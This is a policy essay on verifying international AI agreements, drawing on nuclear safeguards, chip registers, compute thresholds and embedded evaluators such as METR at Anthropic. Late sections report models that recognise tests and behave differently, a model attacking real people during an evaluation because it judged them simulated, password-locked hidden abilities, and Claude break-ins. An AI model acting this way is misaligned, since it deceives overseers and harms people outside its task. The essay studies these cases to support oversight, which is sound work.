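Robichaud's doubt was more justified in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic has paused the release of new advanced models, and an agreement could offer access to models that companies won't sell to everyone. Access to the best cyber defence could even work a little like an American security guarantee, by giving an ally less reason to build its own frontier model. But that access is worth much less if a government can download a Chinese model that is only slightly worse.

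**Access to chips.** Belfield would use export controls to encourage countries to regulate frontier developers. An international AI agency would set the standards, and only countries with a certified regulatory system could import the most advanced chips. Monitoring would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, followed by random audits and, later, chips with built-in features to help with monitoring. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote peaceful uses, for instance by helping countries with skills and computing infrastructure.

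Access to chips is probably the strongest offer available, because chips are scarce and few companies make them. The offer also resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, since outsiders could regain access by meeting the same standards as members. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers stopped needing so much compute. The small training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest this is a real risk. Chips also keep working after a country breaks its promises, whereas a reactor needs regular deliveries of fuel.

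Developers could share safety tools, such as methods for securing model weights, monitoring agents or blocking requests for help with weapons. These would be useful to almost any country, but they make a poor reward for joining an agreement. If the United States withheld them from a country that refused to sign, an accident there would be more likely, and the United States could suffer the consequences too. Giving the tools away makes more sense, provided they don't also make models more capable.

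### Denying China chips while asking for its help

Any serious global limit needs China, and China sees the U.S. chip controls as an attempt to keep it behind. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also said it hoped to resolve differences through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

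The World Internet Conference report argues that export controls make countries less willing and less able to take part in AI safety efforts, and that they have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. The first claim is plausible, though the report was published in China, which has an obvious interest in making it. The second is hard to reconcile with the shortages that Chinese companies describe.

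Supporters of the controls can answer that a larger American lead gives American developers more time to be cautious. They can spend some months on safety without losing first place if Chinese developers are two years behind, but not if they are two months behind. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits and inspections that China would otherwise refuse.

These two uses conflict, because the United States can bargain with its lead only if it is willing to give that lead up. Chinese leaders also have reason to doubt that any relaxation would last, given how often American policy changed between January 2025 and November 2026. They might also see a limit agreed while China is short of chips as another Baruch Plan, meant to lock in an American lead.

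The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to cooperate on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries than on limiting their own. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep terrorists from getting AI models that can help make biological weapons. Neither would have to give up its competitive position in AI, although Chinese companies might have to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models.

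In a wider deal, rented computing may be better to offer than chips. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer that breaks its promises, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. Licences under the November rule could therefore depend on safety conditions, such as letting outside experts test a model before its release. The United States would still take some risk, because a customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained. The data centre or an inspector would also need to be able to tell what the customer was using the chips for.

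## Checking that the rules are kept

Rivals who agree to limit AI will each want evidence that the other is complying. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1960s. They can weigh nuclear materials and detect tiny traces of them, but they still missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Some of their methods, such as counting, sealing and filming, would work on AI chips today. Most methods for reliably finding out what the chips are computing still need years of research.

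### How IAEA safeguards work

Under safeguards, every NPT party without nuclear weapons must first declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where it is. It also submits the floor plans of its nuclear facilities, which inspectors check during and after construction to confirm that the layout doesn't make cheating easy.

Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that even false declarations help, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA thought was very likely a secret reactor.

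Inspectors then check the accounts. A nuclear facility regularly measures everything it holds, and the IAEA calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 150 kg and ships out 120 kg. It should have 430 kg. If it measures only 427 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal, because material sticks to the inside of pipes and instruments are not perfectly accurate, so inspectors must judge whether a gap is too big to have these causes.

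Much of the work on site is simple. IAEA inspectors count containers, tip cans to test their weight, take radiation readings and send some samples to laboratories. They choose what to check at random. If a state has secretly emptied 10 of 1,000 cans, an inspector who opens 100 of them has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, so the last count still holds if the seal is intact.

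### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA judges how much missing material would matter using a measure called a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", according to *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which needs more work before it is usable in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacturing, so smaller quantities can explode.

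The IAEA also aims to notice within a set time if a significant quantity goes missing. The deadline is one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA assumes the state has already built the secret facilities it needs, tested the process and assembled the rest of the bomb.

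Accounting gets less reliable as plants get bigger. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA has to depend more on cameras, seals and instruments that run continuously at such plants. An accounting system for AI chips would have the same weakness in countries with many chips.

### What Iraq hid

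Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found all of it there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much stronger powers by the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no right to enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

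Iraq had also planned to misuse the material that inspectors were watching. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and make a single bomb, hoping to finish the extraction before the IAEA noticed. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

In 1997 governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which about 140 states have since brought into force. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at short notice and can ask to see almost any location to resolve a question. They can also wipe surfaces and test for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely.

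Baker finds that this stronger system has had no known major failures, while the older one repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. That is encouraging, but only a few states have tried to cheat under the stronger rules, and undetected violations can't be counted. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary, so a state planning to cheat can decline it.

As with nuclear inspections in Iraq, checking declared data centres, however thoroughly, would not reveal undeclared ones. Inspectors would need a separate way to look for those.

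### How Americans and Soviets checked each other

The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only at selected facilities and can withdraw material from them, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI treaty would instead have to concentrate on the countries most advanced in AI, so the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other are a closer precedent.

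The first US-Soviet agreements to limit strategic weapons, signed in 1972, relied on each country's own satellites and other intelligence. Both countries promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Some later treaties required them to open the roofs of missile shelters so that satellites could see inside.

Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They watched the fence and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they stayed out of the factory. They usually needed only a tape measure or scales, and used an X-ray scanner for harder cases. The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons added exchanges of data from missile test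 flights and largely banned encrypting it.

Each side had a reason to behave because it was both inspecting and being inspected. An American official who harassed Soviet inspectors in Utah could expect the same treatment for Americans in Votkinsk. Inspectors could also confirm that a truck carried no banned missile without learning much about how the missiles worked. With AI, it is much harder to check compliance without revealing how the systems work.

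### Who inspected under past treaties

A database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre lists 99 ways of checking compliance, drawn from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses it to compare who did the checking.

| | Treaties between two countries | Treaties among many countries |
|---|---|---|
| Countries inspect each other | 95% | Less common |
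| An institution's inspectors do it | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Promises not to interfere with satellites and similar monitoring | All 10 in the database | None |

Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did.

Two practical advantages of a neutral body partly explain this pattern. It spares a hundred countries the 4,950 separate pairings they would need to all inspect each other, and its findings are harder to dismiss as political. But the figures behind this pattern come from a two-day research event and cover a small set of treaties, many of them between the same two countries. They record which checks governments chose and don't measure how well those checks worked. Even among treaties with many members, more than half of the checks did not use an institution's inspectors.

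Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and also visit sites. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. The inspectorate would struggle to recruit, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. For an agreement between the United States and China alone, the Uppsala data suggests a simpler arrangement, in which each country sends its own experts and sets their pay.

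### Krawec's map from nuclear tools to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. For each one, Krawec asked how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | What it needs | Feasibility |
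|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments, leaks and incidents | Funding, but nobody's permission | High |
| Voluntary extra reports from states | Developers publish more about compute, test results and misuse | Companies' goodwill | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | An authority that can demand it | Low |

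The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags, often in less than an hour a day. An independent research group could build a similar database on AI fairly cheaply.

The most feasible tool in the table also provides the weakest evidence. A public database would miss anything a developer managed to keep secret, and a voluntary report contains only what the company chooses to disclose. Krawec proposes comparing sources, as the IAEA does, because a false statement in one may conflict with another. That should catch careless cheating, but a government determined to hide a training run would keep it out of all the public sources. Only the hardware list, which Krawec rates as least feasible, would give inspectors something physical to count.

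### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted an IAEA framework to rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Owners and users of that much computing would declare it confidentially. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work really happened as described.
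- The models, data and code involved meet the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large secret stock of chips.

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a sensible cheater will build one. The system's real detection rate is therefore about 30%, and improving the other checks won't raise it.

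Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather the evidence. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to record the data passing between them and the other to measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually cover all four points, so a weakness in one would not make the whole system fail. Checking compliance does not settle which rules would make AI safer, because inspectors could prove that a developer stayed below a compute limit even if the limit were set at the wrong level.

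### How many chips a large training run needs

Counting chips is useful only if dangerous training needs a lot of them. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, on chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. The run then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

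Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing the run in that time takes about 32,000 chips. A developer that takes a year needs only about 8,000. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so the 90-day run draws about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town, and the year-long run draws about 11.

Better algorithms reduce these numbers. The table is again based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year and that chips do not get faster.

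| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 250 |

If the halving took eight months, the 90-day figure after five years would be about 180 chips. Chips twice as fast would halve every number. A group of 250 chips would fit in an ordinary office building and use about as much power as a supermarket.

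The fewer chips a country needs to move secretly, the more chips inspectors have to check. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 32,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 96% chance of asking for at least one that is missing. If the country needs to move only 1,000 chips, that chance falls below 10%, and inspectors would have to ask for about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95%.

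In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limit. The panel would lower the limit whenever someone reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection. Baker and colleagues accept that checks of this kind probably can't hold back a particular ability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that people can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by also limiting chip production, but at a high cost.

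### Finding the chips

A chip register like the one Belfield proposes would track each advanced chip from the factory until it is destroyed. Chips already in use are harder to register than new ones. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about twenty of the 90-day runs in the example. The IAEA has a similar problem when a country first joins, because it must work out whether the country's initial declaration left anything out.

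*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Alternatively, chips could be located remotely, by having several servers in known places send each chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If a reply arrives within 10 thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another machine could then answer in its place.

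Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, and a site with 5,000 chips may not stand out. Satellites and electricity records would still help find the biggest data centres.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing. One way to check is to repeat part of the work. A developer would save copies of its model at regular points during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check that they got nearly the same result. Rerunning 1% of the work in the 32,000-chip example would occupy about 320 chips for 90 days. Both sides would have to trust the computers involved. Inspectors would also need further tests to catch faked records, because researchers have found ways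 to produce records of training that never took place.

Inspectors would also check that the declared work accounts for all of a data centre's capacity. Power meters could show whether the chips were busier than the declared work required. As with measuring plutonium at a big plant, a small percentage error could hide a large amount. In a country with a million chips, a 1% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to complete the example run in about 290 days.

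Another method would make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange huge updates, whereas answering a user's question requires sending only a little text in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would not need to see any code. But the method targets pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate answers, which the slow connections allow, so the method will probably become less useful as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

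### Proving which model was tested

A developer could pass a safety test by submitting a harmless model and then releasing a different one. To prevent this, inspectors can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. If the tested model and the model running in the data centre have the same fingerprint, they are the same model.

The developer will not want to hand over the model's weights, and the tester may not want to reveal the test questions. Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which runs a program both sides have approved without letting either see the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

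Confidential computing may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's related security technologies in 2024 alone. Many hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture, so removing them could require replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

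Separate devices attached to the chips avoid some of this expense, because engineers could design them purely for security and add them to existing data centres. But a government might suspect its rival of designing the device to spy on it or switch off its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides can take apart, and a rule that no single party can shut down another's chips.

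### Where nuclear experience stops helping

Nuclear inspectors can track plutonium through material accounting, but model weights are easy to copy, so counting a model's declared copies can't show that no others exist. Inspectors can still count the chips needed for training, which makes a limit on training much easier to verify than a ban on using a model that already exists. Scher and Thiergart's best option for existing models is to keep the weights inside a few closely guarded data centres and monitor everything that leaves.

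Secrecy was a problem for nuclear inspectors too. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were and accepted foreign inspectors there. Baker argues that governments could similarly disclose the locations of data centres, and that inspections under an AI treaty need not cost more than nuclear safeguards. But inspecting an AI developer could expose more than counting missiles did, because an inspector who saw the weights and training code could take the product itself. Baker's optimism depends on someone developing checks that reveal only whether the developer complied. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could examine both sides' secrets and report only its conclusion, but both governments would first have to trust that system, which they may find as hard as trusting each other.

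**Models that may recognise tests.** The UN's AI panel warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Uranium, by contrast, behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

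A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An inspector would need to know whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, and by how much, but the blogger cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little indication of either.

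A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

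A bad test result is more informative than a good one, because a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. A government could also deliberately train a model to hide an ability until someone enters a password, and researchers have already built models that do this. Examining a model's internal workings might eventually show whether its good results are genuine, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that such methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Until they do, limits on chips and compute would be a more reliable basis for a treaty than safety tests, even though compute is only a rough guide to danger.

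### What works now and what needs research

The time estimates below date from 2024 to 2026 and assume that governments cooperate and pay for the work.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public database of AI activity | Could start soon (Krawec) | Misses secrets |
| Visiting data centres, counting chips, installing cameras | Could start immediately with access (Scher and Thiergart) | Doesn't show what chips compute |
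| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues) | Fails if the few people involved stay loyal |
| Secure processors attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation (Scher and Thiergart) | Each side may fear spying or sabotage |
| Confidential tests of a model | Basic versions soon (Scher and Thiergart) | Governments may be able to break them |
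| Reliable security inside the chips themselves | No date, possibly after replacing millions of chips (Baker and colleagues) | Cost and distrust of manufacturers |
| Tests that prove a model is safe | No date | Unsolved science |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres as a whole "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. This would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and one computing centre that both sides had checked and trusted. The researchers are much less hopeful about mobile devices that run AI in sensitive settings, such as weapons, because few armies would let a rival examine them.

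A few years is quick for arms control but slow for AI. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, the work that takes 32,000 chips in the example will take only 4,000 by the end of a three-year programme. Simple inspections could begin much sooner, and whistleblowers or embedded evaluators could partly make up for the missing technology.

The nuclear history Baker describes supports starting with an incomplete system. Safeguards covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a country, and American and Soviet inspectors counted intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI, the obvious first step is a chip register with occasional visits to the biggest data centres. With a register that opened in 2027, inspectors could follow most new chips from the factory, but they would still have to track down the millions of advanced chips already in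 use.

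## Inspection and self-regulation inside private companies

Someone working inside an AI company could find out how carefully it trains its models, which can't be learned by counting its chips. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants and large banks have all had to let outsiders check on them. This seems to have worked best in American nuclear power, where companies inspected each other and a government regulator could shut them down. Bank examiners had excellent access but still didn't prevent some of the biggest bank failures in American history.

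### How nuclear utilities came to inspect each other

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 nearly bankrupted the plant's owner and turned much of the American public against nuclear power. That autumn, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards. It also found that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as then organised, was unfit for its job. In December, the utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

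About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes its own staff and experienced people from other utilities. For about two weeks, the team watches operators, interviews staff and checks maintenance, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but has shown them to the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting, so a bad rating embarrasses an executive in front of the others.

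A bad rating also costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer covers damage only at plants that belong to INPO. Under federal law, every reactor owner must also contribute if an accident at any American plant causes more harm than that plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now more than $150 million. Each utility therefore has a financial interest in how well the others maintain their reactors.

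In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how pressure from other utilities failed at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised Peach Bottom for years, but its owner took the criticism seriously only after the NRC shut the plant down in March 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left.

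American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's founding. In 1980, the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, but by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Over roughly the same period, plants went from producing less than 60% of their potential output to about 90%. INPO isn't solely responsible for these improvements, because the NRC also tightened its rules and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

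The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have both missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole more than 15 cm deep in the reactor's steel lid. Only a steel lining about 1 cm thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations shares its reports with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in confidence, and in 1992 a federal appeals court refused to make the NRC release them. Secrecy probably helps plant staff speak openly, but secret ratings of an AI developer would do little to reassure its rivals.

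### What the chemical industry agreed to

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore needed help from chemical companies, which had their own reason to cooperate. Western firms had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme in the 1980s, and the whole industry had suffered for it. Trade associations advised the negotiators, companies hosted trial inspections, and industry experts helped shape the rules on trade secrets.

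In 1997, the main American trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. It warned that the convention's restrictions on trade with non-member countries could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

How much inspection a plant faces depends on what it makes. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of it a year gets five days' notice of an inspection, which normally lasts no more than 24 hours. For chemicals that pose a greater risk and have fewer civilian uses, plants get two days' notice and the inspection can last four days. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors made 241 industry visits a year, with about 5,000 sites eligible. At that rate, they would visit an average site about once every 20 years, though they visit riskier sites more often.

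During an inspection, the company can cover equipment, lock away papers and switch off computer screens, but it must then try to answer the inspectors' questions another way. Inspectors can also set their analysis equipment to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, which keeps the rest of the sample's composition secret. Baker wants AI inspections to work in much the same way. The United States still wanted more protection, so its law on chemical inspections bans sending samples abroad for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

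Most problems that inspectors find on routine visits are errors in companies' declarations. This may be because companies are complying, or because a government making weapons would do so at an undeclared site. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none has ever done so.

Chemical inspectors have a great advantage over AI evaluators because they can look for specific molecules, whereas nobody can yet list the features that make an AI model dangerous.

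### Examiners inside banks

American regulators have long stationed examiners full-time at the largest banks, where they can see confidential records and question staff. The regulators can also order a bank to change its practices.

Examiners from two agencies worked inside Citigroup before the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2007, the bank disclosed $55 billion of exposure to risky American mortgages, including about $43 billion in securities it had considered almost perfectly safe. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study its failings. Beim found that the New York Fed's supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one person told him that this began within three weeks of a supervisor's arrival.

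Some supervisors also depended on the banks for income. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the lenders it oversaw, and Washington Mutual alone paid 12–15% of the total. Lenders could choose their regulator by changing their legal form, and the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

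By contrast, examiners had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. But its supervisors were slow to insist on changes. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

These failures suggest that placing examiners inside a company does little good if they won't challenge its managers or can't make them act. The failures don't prove that bank supervision is useless, since nobody sees the collapses that examiners prevent.

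### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited bank supervisors as the precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies. On 12 September, he committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators and called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models themselves.

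Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for such work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

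Anthropic itself will pay for the work. It would prefer money from a shared industry fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

This is in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists independence among evaluators' needs and rules out owning shares in the company they assess. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture's reliance on Anthropic's products is probably the bigger worry, because Accenture would not want to damage the relationship.

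METR, a nonprofit, is a more convincing choice of inspector. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides for itself what falls into those categories.

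Outside scrutiny had already helped before the METR team arrived. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test runs and disclosed three of the four break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the fourth in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It might not have found the fourth case so soon if it hadn't had to prepare the records for an outsider.

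### What METR concluded, and what it could not check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models pose a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In February, the company had called this risk very low. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. If that is true, the lack of serious misbehaviour in Anthropic's records is reassuring.

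The claim matters because a clean record is more reassuring when monitoring is more likely to expose a misaligned model. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. If monitoring would expose such a model 90% of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 1%. If monitoring would expose it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%.

On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher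 risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Their reassurance will not last long, because it depends on limits to the models' abilities, and the models are becoming more capable. It also depends on Anthropic's honesty. The three reviewers started before the new access terms existed and worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could not compare its claims with the underlying records.

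Even reading a company's report closely can reveal mistakes, though. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had since appeared. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

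METR saw more as the year went on, but Anthropic kept some control over what METR could publish. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final wording. The last row of the table covers METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Published | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
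|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of access to the model | Could edit the summary |
| 20 October, on misalignment risk | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| 5 November, on the speed of AI research | Scores of unreleased models, internal training measurements, interviews with researchers | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

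In the November study, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they did not try the unreleased models. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable worry when developers are competing, but METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

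Evaluators could show the full evidence to a government body in confidence, as INPO does with the NRC. CAISI is an obvious candidate because it already tests unreleased models. Evaluators would also have to protect the evidence from spies. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment should reduce this danger.

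### How AI compares with the three industries

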